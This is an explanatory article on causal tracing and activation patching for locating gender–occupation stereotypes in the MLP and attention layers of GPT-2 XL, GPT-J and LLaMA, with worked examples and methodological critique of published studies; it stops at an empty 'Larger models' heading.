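# Causal tracing of gender–occupation associations in language models: which MLP layers and token positions

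## How causal tracing works on a gendered prompt

Causal tracing identifies which internal parts of a neural network carry the information behind a particular output. Researchers damage the network's input, restore one internal value to what it was before the damage, and measure how much of the original output returns. In work on gender and occupations, the output is a pronoun.

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) reports that LLaMA 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, gives "she" a probability of 39% and "he" 4% after "The nurse laughed because". After "The lifeguard laughed because", the model gives "he" 26% and "she" 11%. Neither sentence indicates the person's gender, so the difference must come from associations with the two occupation words that the model learned in training. Causal tracing is a way to look for where in the model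 these words trigger those associations.

Causal tracing grew out of research on gender bias. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied a statistical framework for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step to gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-2 models. The intermediate steps were single neurons and attention heads. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, and used random noise to damage the input.

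### The parts of the model

A language model of this kind takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces that software cuts text into before the model processes it. Most common words are one token, but longer or rarer words are split into several. For example, "entrepreneur" becomes "entrepr", "ene" and "ur" (Prakash and Lee, 2024, *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*). Much of the research concerns the last token of the occupation word, called the last occupation token, because it is the first position where the model has the whole word to work with.

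Each token starts as an embedding, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B) that the model looks up for that token. A stack of layers then processes the embeddings, 32 layers in the case of LLaMA 7B. Each layer contains an attention component and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer), and each of the two adds its output to a running vector at every token position. That running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, slightly simplified, the residual stream *h* at token position *i* after layer *l* is

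h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP layer adds.

Attention computes its output from the residual stream at position *i* and at all earlier positions, so it can move information from one word to a later one. An MLP layer takes only the vector at its own position, so it can't move information between positions. It multiplies that vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the final token alone.

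In "The nurse laughed because", the final token is "because", and the word that matters is two positions earlier. So attention has to carry something from "nurse" to "because", directly or by way of "laughed". That leaves MLP layers with two quite different opportunities to contribute. At the occupation, they might add a female association to the vector for "nurse" before attention passes it on. At "because", they might turn whatever attention has delivered into a preference for one pronoun. (Nothing can happen at "The", because information only flows forward and "The" comes before the occupation.)

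A site is a combination of component type, layer and token position, such as the layer 5 MLP at the last occupation token. Because models differ in depth, the layer ranges here are relative. Lower layers are roughly the first 30% from the input, middle layers are the next 25%, and mid-upper layers lie between about 55% and 95% of total depth.

### The three runs

Causal tracing passes the same prompt through the model three times.

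1. In the clean run, the model processes "The nurse laughed because" normally. The researcher stores every activation, meaning every vector that any component produces at any position, and notes the probabilities of "he" and "she".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of "nurse" before the first layer. The model then computes as usual, but on an input from which the occupation is more or less illegible. The preference for "she" shrinks or disappears.
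3. In the restored run, the damaged prompt goes through again, and at one site the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one from the clean run. Everything downstream of that site recomputes without further interference.

Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of the model, with a number at each site.

Those numbers need a score. A natural choice is the gender gap, G = P(he) − P(she), which is negative when the model favours "she". Two differences then summarise the experiment:

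Total effect = G(clean) − G(corrupted)

Indirect effect of a site = G(restored at that site) − G(corrupted)

The total effect is the change that the damage causes. The indirect effect is the part of that change that restoring one activation undoes. The word "indirect" comes from medical statistics, and Vig and colleagues explain it with a drug whose side effects lead patients to take aspirin. The drug affects recovery both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In a language model, the site being tested corresponds to the aspirin.

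Here is the arithmetic for one site, with invented probabilities:

| Run (all numbers invented) | P(he) | P(she) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| Corrupted | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Restored: layer 5 MLP at the last occupation token | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.11 |

The total effect is −0.35 − 0.05 = −0.40. The indirect effect is −0.11 − 0.05 = −0.16. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share recovered, 40%. The corrupted run in this example leans slightly towards "he" because that is a realistic default. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the LLaMA models favour male pronouns overall, after accounting for the occupations' gender associations.

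*Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the absolute value of the gap instead of the signed gap, so a strong preference for either pronoun counts as bias. On the invented numbers, the three scores become 0.35, 0.05 and 0.11. The total effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.06, so the share recovered drops to 20%, even though the runs are the same. The two measures can even move in opposite directions relative to the clean run. If restoring some other site moved the model from its slight lean towards "he" to perfect balance, the signed gap would move closer to its clean value, but the absolute gap would fall to zero, which counts as a loss of bias.

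Another option is the logit difference, where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend this metric in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and rescale it as above, so that 0 means no improvement over the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery. The invented example scores 0.37 on that scale.

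### Noise, windows and frozen MLPs

The noise in the second run comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. Its standard deviation is usually three times that of the embeddings, a compromise between too little noise and too much. Limisiewicz and colleagues, who added noise only to the occupation word, plotted the pronoun probabilities against the noise level and concluded that anything lower would leave some of the stereotype in place. More noise could also remove the information that the subject of the sentence is a person, so that neither "he" nor "she" would be a sensible continuation. Cai and colleagues use the same noise level but apply it to every token in the sentence, which damages the verb and the conjunction as well.

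There is also a choice about what to restore. Putting back the whole residual stream at a position restores everything that all the layers so far have accumulated there. Putting back one MLP output restores much less. It follows from the layer equation that the residual stream just after that layer becomes

h(restored) = h(corrupted) + [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

so the noisy embedding is still in the sum, along with everything that lower layers computed from it. One corrected term among dozens often moves the output very little. For this reason Cai and colleagues, like Meng and colleagues before them, restore MLP outputs in windows of ten neighbouring layers at once and assign the result to the layer near the middle. Limisiewicz and colleagues restore a single MLP layer at a time.

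Restoring a window of layers makes weak effects visible, but makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible. A peak at layer 5 in a map with ten-layer windows means that restoring layers 1 to 10 together had a large effect. That effect could come from layer 2, layer 9, or several layers that only work in combination. Zhang and Nanda therefore read such results as joint effects of the whole window and advise trying single layers first.

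Restoring the residual stream does not by itself show which layers supply the gender association. Suppose a researcher restores the clean vector at the last occupation token in layer 2, and the model predicts "she" again. The vector may already have contained the female association, or it may have contained only the identity of the word, with the MLP layers above adding the association once they had a clean input. Meng and colleagues devised a variant to separate these possibilities. They record the output of every MLP layer at that position in the corrupted run, then restore the clean vector while forcing the MLP layers to produce their recorded outputs. With the MLPs frozen in this way, the restored vector can influence the prediction only along paths that avoid them.

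The gap between the two versions shows how much of the recovery depends on later MLP layers. If restoring layer 2 recovers 70% of the total effect normally but 15% with frozen MLPs (again, invented figures), most of the recovery depended on later MLP layers. If restoring layer 20 recovers 60% either way, the vector at layer 20 already held the information used at the final token. Cai and colleagues applied this comparison to gender and ran a matching version that freezes attention. Freezing complicates the comparison because a frozen MLP keeps its output from the noised run, which removes the clean contribution and also adds a corrupted one.

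Maps from single prompts are erratic, so researchers average the results of many prompts. Meng and colleagues averaged across 1,000 factual statements, and Cai and colleagues across 1,000 sentences containing occupations. Occupation words differ in length, so position 3 can be "laughed" in one prompt and the second half of an occupation in another. Limisiewicz and colleagues handle this by sorting positions into six groups: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the first token after it, any further tokens, and the last token of the prompt.

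Averaging the signed gender gap across occupations can hide a site's effect. Indirect effects of −0.16 for "nurse" and +0.16 for "lifeguard" average to zero, although the site matters for both. Using the absolute gap avoids this cancellation. The other solution is to account for the direction each occupation is expected to lean, which requires ratings of the occupations.

### Stereotypes, definitions and the professions prompts

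Some words, such as "king" and "actress", have a gender as part of their meaning. This is definitional gender (some papers call it "factual"), and a model that follows "The king laughed because" with "he" is using it correctly. "Nurse" has no gender by definition, so a model's tendency to follow it with "she" reflects a stereotype, called stereotypical gender. A trace on "nurse" alone can't distinguish the two kinds, since both affect the choice of pronoun and may well use some of the same model components. The distinction matters most to anyone who wants to remove the stereotype and leave the meaning of "king" intact.

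Most of the research relies on word lists from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a study of gender in word embeddings. Ten US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether each of 327 occupations was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Each occupation's rating, from 0 to 10, was the number of workers who saw a stereotype. The researchers asked about stereotypes rather than the workers' own biases, reasoning that people agree more about stereotypes and may find them easier to discuss.

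Counting phrases in a corpus would have been a poor substitute, because phrase counts can point in the opposite direction from the association a model learns. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they consider unusual, yet the embedding for "nurse" was closer to "female" than to "male".

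In the form that later studies use, each occupation has two scores between −1 and 1, one for definition and one for stereotype, with negative values for female. "Lifeguard" has a definitional score of 0 and a stereotypical score of 0.6. Limisiewicz and colleagues use these scores to solve the cancellation problem. For each site they fit the equation

G = a_s · (stereotypical score) + a_f · (definitional score) + b

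to the gender gaps in the restored runs. A large a_s means that, with this site restored, the pronouns follow the stereotypes closely; a large a_f means the same for definitions. The constant b captures any lean towards "he" that has nothing to do with the occupation.

Most of the prompts derive from the Professions dataset of Vig and colleagues, who combined 17 templates, typically of the form "The [occupation] [verb] because", with 169 occupations from the Bolukbasi list to make 2,873 prompts. They kept only occupations that GPT-2 processes as a single token, so they didn't have to choose which part of the word to examine.

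The verb also affects the gender gap. When Limisiewicz and colleagues averaged LLaMA's gap over all occupations, "yelled", "slept", "was fired" and "was promoted" shifted it strongly towards "he", and they dropped the templates in which these verbs had the largest effect. Any study that keeps such templates measures the combined effect of the occupation and the verb, though adding noise only to the occupation should leave the verb's effect mostly unchanged. The gender gap also excludes singular "they". Vig and colleagues tested it separately but found the results hard to interpret, because "they" after "The accountant said that" may refer to some other group of people.

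### Swapping one prompt into another

Swap patching is a more precise alternative to adding noise. The researcher runs two prompts, such as "The nurse laughed because" and "The lifeguard laughed because", and copies an activation from one into the same site in the other. If inserting the layer 5 MLP output for "lifeguard" into the nurse prompt makes "he" more likely, that activation carries some difference between the two occupations that affects the pronoun.

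In the original experiments, Vig and colleagues took neuron values from a prompt such as "The man said that" and inserted them into "The nurse said that". They divided the probability of the unexpected pronoun by that of the stereotypical one. For the nurse prompt, "he" had a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect of a neuron uses the same formula, but the text still reads "nurse" and only that neuron takes its value from the "man" prompt.

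Prakash and Lee take MLP outputs from one of two fixed donors, "wrestler" or "nanny", insert them at the last occupation token of other prompts, and count how often the order of "he" and "she" reverses. The approach also works when there is no pronoun to predict. *It's How You Ask* (2026) swaps activations between two versions of the same request that differ in gender-associated phrasing, and scores each swap by KL divergence, which measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another.

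Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words over adding noise wherever the prompts allow it. They worry that a noisy embedding is unlike anything the model processed in training, so later components may malfunction for reasons unrelated to the missing word. The choice of method can change which layers appear important. Swapping is also more selective. A swap between "nurse" and "lifeguard" preserves the information that the word is a singular noun for a person with a job, whereas noise removes that information along with the gender association.

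But the selectivity of a swap depends on the pair of occupations. Nurses and lifeguards differ in more than their stereotypes (one works in a hospital, the other by a pool), so a swap will also transfer some information about hospitals and pools. To cover every token of the word, a swap also needs occupations with the same number of tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces the difference between the two prompts, and that the researcher has to know what that difference includes.

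### What a high indirect effect shows

If the layer 5 MLP at the last occupation token recovers 40% of the total effect, then this one activation is enough to bring back 40% of the preference for "she" in an otherwise damaged run. This causal result is stronger than finding that a classifier can detect gender in the activation, because a network can contain information that has no influence on its output.

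A high indirect effect at layer 5 does not show that the association is stored there, because some sites have high indirect effects by construction, whether or not they store the association. Restoring the residual stream at "because" after the last layer always recovers 100%, whatever the prompt, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. If the noise affects only a single-token occupation, restoring that token's embedding also recovers 100%, since doing so removes the noise.

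The same thing happens less visibly in the layers in between. A clean activation from layer 5 comes from a run in which every layer below it had undamaged input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output repairs the prediction completely, so the attention head never shows up in the trace, although the neuron depends on it. Likewise, if restoring an MLP layer's output recovers "she", that layer might be passing on an association that an earlier layer had already attached to "nurse".

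Causal tracing also tests whether restoring a component is sufficient to recover the prediction, which is different from whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two small circuits, which can be adapted to the nurse example. Suppose "she" requires contributions from the MLPs in both layer 3 and layer 6. Restoring either one alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so the trace misses two essential components. Restoring a window that contains both would reveal them, which is an advantage of using windows. Now suppose either layer is enough by itself. Restoring either one recovers the full effect, so their shares add up to 200%, but damaging only one of them in an uncorrupted run would change nothing.

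To test whether a site is necessary, one has to do the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run and checking whether the preference for "she" breaks down. Passing both tests would show only that the site's activations carry the association on prompts like the ones in the experiment. Testing whether the weights of that MLP layer hold the association requires an experiment that changes them.

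## GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: lower MLP layers at the occupation token

Cai and colleagues traced two models and found a similar pattern in both. The largest MLP effects were in the lower layers at the last occupation token, and the largest attention effects were in the upper layers at the final token. They concluded that lower MLP layers associate the occupation word with a gender, and that attention later carries this information to the position where the model predicts the pronoun. The evidence for the two locations is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of how they are connected.

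The models are GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-J, a 2021 model from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-J has a slightly different design. Meng and colleagues point out that its attention and MLP work in parallel within a layer, so an MLP layer can't use what attention in the same layer has just gathered. Cai and colleagues use the potentially confusing term "occupational pronouns" for occupation words such as "nurse". The only pronouns they measure are "he" and "she".

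### The sentences behind the average

The trace averages over 1,000 sentences that the researchers describe as biased, such as "The nurse is crying because". They don't explain how they chose these 1,000. They do explain how they generated a larger set for LSDM, the editing method in the second half of their paper, and the traced sentences may well come from the same procedure:

1. Take 299 occupations, of which 269 count as male and 30 as female.
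2. Give the model "The [occupation]" and let it continue the sentence, 6,000 times at each of four fixed lengths.
3. From each batch of 6,000, keep the 500 sentences with the highest perplexity, meaning the ones that the model itself finds most surprising.
4. From those 500, keep the five with the largest absolute gender gap.

This gives 20 sentences per occupation and 5,980 in total, out of about 7.2 million candidates. The researchers give no reason for preferring surprising sentences. Perhaps they wanted to avoid thousands of near-duplicates.

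Selecting one sentence in 1,200 partly for the size of its gap will raise the average gap. In GPT-J, noise reduced the absolute gap by 0.354 on average. An absolute gap can't fall below zero, so the gap in the clean runs must have averaged at least 0.354. On ordinary template prompts with the same 299 occupations, Cai and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.234 in GPT-J. The average gap for the traced sentences is therefore at least about 1.5 times the average for the templates, as one would expect if the researchers selected the sentences for their gaps.

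Some selection is reasonable, because tracing requires a preference to restore. Meng and colleagues likewise traced only facts that the model already completed correctly. But the gender gap depends on the whole sentence, so picking the largest gaps also favors sentences in which other words widen the gap. A continuation like "The mechanic kissed his wife because" (an invented example) would rank high in step 4, and none of the steps would remove it, even though "his" would account for part of the gap that the trace is meant to explain. Such words can't account for the whole gap, because restoring activations at the occupation word brings back much of it, which wouldn't happen if the occupation were irrelevant.

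The average indirect effect also depends on the ratio of male to female occupations. If the 1,000 sentences follow the proportions of the list, about 900 of them concern male occupations. A site with an indirect effect of 0.10 for female occupations and zero for male ones would then average only 0.01 overall and would probably be invisible on the map.

Female and male occupations may behave differently. The occupation list comes from the code that accompanies *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of their study of GPT-2. For GPT-2 XL, they report an average total effect of 255 for female occupations and 89 for male ones, measured as the proportional change in the pronoun ratio. These labels may be swapped. The reported average over both groups is 225, which is far too close to 255 for a list with 29 female and 130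 male occupations. Swapping the labels gives a weighted average of almost exactly 225. Either way, the effects differ by a factor of nearly three, so an average dominated by one group is weak evidence about the other.

The list also contains words that are gendered by definition. Vig and colleagues include "nun", "waitress", "monk" and "dad" among their occupations, but left such words out when they calculated total effects. Cai and colleagues mention removing ten neutral words but no others. If the words gendered by definition stayed in, the trace mixes stereotypes with word meanings, and a site that handles only "nun" and "dad" would look the same as one that handles "nurse".

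### Noise on every token

With noise on the whole sentence, Cai and colleagues measured an average total effect of 0.229 in GPT-2 XL and 0.354 in GPT-J, meaning that the clean gap was larger than the corrupted one by about 23 and 35 percentage points, respectively.

Part of that drop may have nothing to do with gender. A model that can no longer read "because" has less reason to expect a pronoun. Suppose "he" and "she" both fall to 1% because the model has no idea what kind of word comes next. The gap is then zero, and the full clean gap counts as total effect, although what the model lost may be the grammar of the sentence as much as the stereotype about nurses. (On the templates, GPT-J gives "he" and "she" a combined 36%, so a gap can easily shrink simply because pronouns become less likely.)

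Adding noise to "because" as well as the occupation word makes the test harder for any site at the occupation word. Restoring an MLP output at "nurse" brings back information about the nurse, but "because" is still noisy, and the gap can recover only if the model still predicts a pronoun. Sites at the final token have an advantage because their clean activations encode both that a pronoun comes next and which pronoun is more likely. A peak at the occupation word is therefore more convincing than the same peak would be with noise on the occupation alone.

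Meng and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem in their work on facts. When they added noise to the token after the subject as well as to the subject, the effects weakened somewhat but stayed in the same places. This is mildly reassuring for the gender trace, where the noise covers the entire sentence.

### Two peaks

In both models, the residual stream has high indirect effects in the lower layers at the last occupation token and in the upper layers at the final token. To find out which components produce these effects, Cai and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. The effects at the occupation token reappeared when they restored MLP outputs, and those at the final token reappeared when they restored attention outputs.

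| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 6 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 28 |
| Average total effect | 0.229 | 0.354 |
| MLP peak | Lower layers, last occupation token | Lower layers, last occupation token (more pronounced) |
| Attention peak | Upper layers, final token | Upper layers, final token (more pronounced) |
| Other MLP contributions | Upper layers, around layer 35 | None reported |
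| Share of the model in one ten-layer window | 21% | 36% |

The researchers rightly present the attention peak as unsurprising, because only attention can move information about the occupation to the final token. They treat the MLP peak as the discovery, since nothing in the model's design requires MLP layers to matter most early, in the middle of the sentence.

They locate the MLP peak only approximately. They publish the indirect effects as heat maps, without values or error margins, so one can't calculate what share of the 0.229 or 0.354 any site recovers. In the text, they refer to "bottom" MLP layers without naming a peak layer. When they later edit these layers, they choose layers 3 to 8, which in GPT-J are roughly 10% to 30% of the way through the model.

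Both peaks stand out more in GPT-J. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models with different parameters transfer bias in somewhat different ways. The method could also explain the difference, because each restoration covers ten layers, which is more than a third of GPT-J but only about a fifth of GPT-2 XL.

In GPT-2 XL, but not in GPT-J, upper MLP layers also contribute. Cai and colleagues give layer 35 as an example, almost three quarters of the way up, but don't name the token position or explain the contribution. If these layers act at the final token, they might be turning the information delivered by attention into a preference for one pronoun, which would add a stage to the process that the researchers propose for both models. The trace can't locate the contribution much more precisely, because a window centred on layer 35 covers layers 31 to 40.

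It also cannot show whether these upper MLP layers depend on the lower ones, because no window includes both layer 5 and layer 35. Cai and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study in depth how components act together.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They ran the Professions prompts and swapped in activations from versions with "man" or "woman" in place of the occupation. For each pair, they compared the effect of changing both layers with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. The two often differed, so the effect of a pair couldn't be reliably predicted from the separate effects of its layers.

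Some of that difference may come from the score, which is again the proportional change in the ratio of the two pronouns. Suppose changing either of two layers alone triples the ratio. Each change has an effect of 2, and the two effects sum to 4. If the layers act independently, changing both multiplies the ratio by nine, an effect of 8. The extra 4 looks like an interaction, although neither layer has influenced the other.

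Yan and colleagues also searched for the set of MLP neurons with the largest joint effect. In GPT-2 medium, their method selected more neurons from the first layer and fewer from later layers than ranking neurons by individual effect did. That would fit a trace that puts the main MLP contribution near the input. But a search for the largest effect can find combinations that the model never uses in normal operation. In GPT-2 XL, changing at most 2.5% of the neurons produced an effect of 18,852, more than eighty times the 225 that Vig and colleagues measured when they replaced the occupation word itself.

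### Freezing the MLP layers

The peak on the MLP map shows that clean MLP outputs in the lower layers are enough to restore part of the gap. Cai and colleagues repeated the residual stream trace with the MLP layers frozen at their corrupted outputs to test whether the effect of the lower-layer residual stream depends on the MLP layers.

With the MLP layers frozen, clean vectors from the lower layers lost their effect, while those from the upper layers kept nearly all of theirs. So a clean vector for "nurse" near the input can't bring back "she" until MLP layers have processed it. If the embedding of "nurse" already contained a female association in a form that attention could pick up directly, freezing the MLP layers should have made much less difference. Cai and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the lower MLP layers generate the gender bias.

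I would put it less strongly, for two reasons.

A vector inserted after layer 2 of GPT-J has 26 MLP layers ahead of it, all frozen at corrupted values, while a vector inserted after layer 25 has only three. Vectors inserted in the lower layers are therefore likely to lose some of their effect, whatever those layers do. If the test concerns the occupation word, as it did when Meng and colleagues devised it, vectors from the upper layers have little effect to lose, because attention has already copied most of the relevant information from that position.

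Freezing attention instead of the MLP layers is a useful control because it freezes just as many components downstream of the lower layers. If the effect survived, its loss when the MLP layers are frozen would have to be specific to those layers. Cai and colleagues also ran this control, but their text discusses only the MLP result.

### The two-step account

The explanation that the researchers propose, applied to "The nurse is crying because", has two steps:

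1. At the last token of "nurse", the lower MLP layers add a female association to the residual stream.
2. In the upper layers, attention at "because" reads that association and copies it to the final token, where it raises the probability of "she".

The trace shows that lower MLP outputs at the occupation word affect the pronoun the model predicts, but not that these outputs add gender information. Restoring the clean outputs might recover only the word's identity, from which a higher layer could then derive the gender. The frozen-MLP test doesn't rule this out, because it disables the higher MLP layers along with the lower ones.

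The second step requires a link between the two peaks, but the trace measured each peak separately. Upper attention at the final token might read the association from the vector at "nurse", or from the vector at "crying" if earlier attention had already copied it there. One could test the link by restoring the lower MLP outputs at "nurse" while keeping upper attention at the final token fixed at its corrupted output. If the recovery disappeared, the effect of the first site would have to pass through the second. Cai and colleagues report no such experiment.

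Cai and colleagues fill these gaps with earlier research on how models recall facts, and acknowledge that their account draws on it as well as on their own experiments. Meng and colleagues had proposed that MLP layers recall properties of a subject at its last token and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Cai and colleagues also cite Mor Geva and colleagues, who described an enrichment process in which lower MLP layers add many attributes to a subject's vector. On this view, being female would be one more attribute that the model attaches to "nurse", alongside working in a hospital.

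The analogy is plausible, and the matching peaks strengthen it. Vig and colleagues provide some independent support for the early location. When they copied neuron values from "man" or "woman" into the position of the occupation word, the strongest effects came from the embeddings and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers. But copying values at the embedding partly replaces the word, so a large effect there is almost guaranteed and doesn't show where the model would derive a gender from "nurse".

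## LLaMA: one peak at the occupation, another at the end of the prompt

Limisiewicz and colleagues found that restoring MLP outputs in LLaMA brings back gendered predictions in the lower layers at the occupation and in the mid-upper layers at the final token, although their abstract mentions only the mid-upper layers. The region at the occupation resembles the peak that Cai and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The region at the final token has no reported counterpart in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, it might correspond to the contribution around layer 35, whose token position Cai and colleagues did not specify.

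The LLaMA trace is cleaner in some respects, because the noise leaves "laughed because" intact and the researchers restore one MLP output at a time instead of ten. They fit a separate regression for each of the 192 combinations of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers and six groups of token positions.

### What the regression measures

The regression is easiest to follow on an undamaged model. The equation predicts the gender gap from an occupation's stereotypical rating, x_s, and its definitional rating, x_f:

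G = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

For the intact LLaMA 7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues obtained a_s = 0.235, a_f = 0.320 and b = 0.072. Going from the most female stereotype (−1) to the most male one (1) therefore raises the predicted gap by 0.47, and going from the most female definition to the most male one raises it by 0.64. Ideally a stereotype would not affect the pronoun, but here its effect is almost three quarters as large as that of the word's actual meaning.

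"Lifeguard" has a stereotypical rating of 0.6 and a definitional rating of 0, so its predicted gap is

0.235 × 0.6 + 0.320 × 0 + 0.072 = 0.141 + 0 + 0.072 = 0.213

After "The lifeguard laughed because", the model assigns 26% to "he" and 11% to "she", a gap of 15 percentage points. The predicted gap is about six points too high. A third of it (7.2 points) comes from the model's general lean towards "he", which is unrelated to lifeguards.

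The equation fits "nurse" less well. Limisiewicz and colleagues give its stereotypical rating as −0.9 on a conference poster about the same work. With a definitional rating of zero, the equation predicts a gap of −0.14, but the observed gap is −0.35. Errors this large are expected because the two ratings explain only about half of the variance in the gap (R² = 0.494). Some of the remaining variance comes from the verb in the template, and some presumably comes from occupations where the model's associations differ from those of ten American crowdworkers or are more extreme than a straight line allows.

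A trace uses the slopes a_s and a_f where Cai and colleagues used the average indirect effect. When noise hides the occupation, both slopes should fall to roughly zero. Complete recovery would bring them back to 0.235 and 0.320, so a hypothetical stereotypical slope of 0.05 at one site would be about a fifth of full recovery.

The researchers fit the equation to indirect effects rather than to the gaps in the restored runs. This hardly affects the slopes. If the noise has removed the information about the occupation, the corrupted gap is about the same for every occupation in a given template, so subtracting it mostly changes the intercept b.

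The slopes measure only recovery that agrees with the ratings. Suppose LLaMA strongly associates florists with "she" but the crowdworkers rated the word neutral. A site that restored this preference perfectly would add nothing to a_s. The trace therefore detects conventional stereotypes as people described them, and may miss associations peculiar to the model.

Separating the two kinds of gender also requires words on which the two ratings differ, such as "nurse". If a word such as "nun" has strongly female definitional and stereotype ratings, the regression can't separate their effects using that word alone. The researchers chose a test set with this in mind. It contains every occupation whose definitional rating exceeds 0.25 in either direction, plus a fifth of the remaining ones.

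### Two regions in the 7B model

For LLaMA 7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues report the best fit in two regions:

- layers 0–5 at the occupation
- layers 18–25 at the final token

Layer numbering starts at zero, so these are the first six layers and the 19th to 26th of 32. The upper region runs from a little over halfway through the model to about four fifths of the way through.

"Best fit" is a slightly awkward description, because a regression can fit very well and still have a tiny slope. This happens if a site follows the ratings consistently but changes the pronoun's probability by only half a percentage point. "Best fit" probably means high slopes here, since the researchers' maps show the two slopes and the intercept. They don't give the slopes for individual sites in the text, so it is hard to say how much of 0.235 either region recovers, or which matters more.

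The lower-layer region agrees with the traces of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, although the methods differ. In LLaMA, a single layer near the input is enough to produce a visible effect at the occupation, without a ten-layer window.

Adding noise only to the occupation also makes the region at the final token more informative than it would be with noise on the whole sentence. At "because", the corrupted run differs from the clean run only in what attention has carried over from the occupation, so any effect of restoring an MLP output there must originate in the occupation. The restored information might include the fact that the subject is a person, which noise can also remove. Nurses and lifeguards are both people, so restoring that fact should affect b more than the slopes.

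At least two mechanisms could produce the high MLP slopes at the final token, "because". Attention might deliver a vector that already contains "female", which layers 18–25 turn into a higher score for "she". Or attention might deliver something closer to the identity of the occupation, in which case the same layers would have to compute the gender.

The contributions of the two regions may overlap. When the researcher restores the layer 3 MLP at "nurse", the model recomputes everything above it, including layers 18–25 at "because". Part of the effect at the occupation may therefore pass through the upper region, and adding the slopes of the two regions would count that part twice.

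Limisiewicz and colleagues also restored attention outputs and whole layers, and found that the high effects were spread more widely over layers and positions than for MLP outputs. They take this as a sign that attention and whole layers mainly reflect bias from the MLP layers. That interpretation is reasonable for whole layers, which include the MLP outputs, but less convincing for attention, because one would also expect a diffuse map if many attention layers each carried a small part of the information from "nurse" to "because".

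### Negative slopes in the last layers

One might suspect that any MLP layer close enough to the output would have a high slope at the final token.

The last layers of LLaMA 7B are evidence against this, because their slopes are weakly negative. If closeness to the output were enough to produce a high positive slope, these layers should have had the highest. Instead, restoring one of these MLP outputs would tend to move the prediction slightly away from "she" in the nurse prompt and slightly away from "he" in the lifeguard prompt.

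Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that the last MLP layers tend to counter the model's bias. That describes their effect on these prompts, but the effect may not be specific to gender. The layers could be moderating any prediction that has become too confident by that point, in which case a similar reversal should appear when the model completes a sentence about capitals or sports. The gender trace alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the researchers had a practical reason to leave the last two layers out of their later edit, because including them made the results worse on both bias and language modelling.

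### Why the researchers chose the mid-upper layers

LLaMA has one MLP peak in the lowest layers at the occupation word, much as the GPT models do, and another in the mid-upper layers at the final token. In their abstract, Limisiewicz and colleagues write that mid-upper feed-forward layers are most prone to convey bias, but they don't mention a token position. A reader could easily assume that this peak is also at the occupation word and conclude that the LLaMA and GPT studies disagree about its depth.

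The researchers say they concentrated on the upper region because they wanted to edit layers without damaging words like "king", and the mid-upper layers appeared to convey less definitional gender. They also expected information in these layers to be more likely to generalise to occupations outside the training set. They do not cite a larger effect as a reason.

The expectation about generalising makes sense given the position. At the occupation, an MLP layer receives a different vector for "nurse", "midwife" and "receptionist", and it may well produce the female association separately for each. An edit that changes its response to "nurse" could leave its response to "midwife" unchanged. The token "because" is the same in every prompt, and by that position the three occupations might share a single signal that favours "she". Changing how the layer handles that signal would affect all three.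 A trace on known occupations doesn't test this argument about where an edit should work best, however.

To construct the edit, the researchers took the vectors representing stereotypes from the last token of the prompt, consistent with this choice. Because an MLP layer uses the same weights at every position, editing them also changes what the layer does at "nurse".

The claim about definitional gender has weaker support. On their poster, Limisiewicz and colleagues report as a finding that the weights for stereotypical and definitional gender are in the same layers, and they describe the mid-upper MLP layers as responsible for both. This is compatible with the claim if the mid-upper layers convey less definitional gender than the lower ones but still a good deal of it. In that case, choosing the right layers wouldn't be enough to separate the two kinds of gender information. The edit supports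 this, since it reduced the 7B model's definitional slope from 0.320 to 0.038 along with the stereotypical one.

### Larger models

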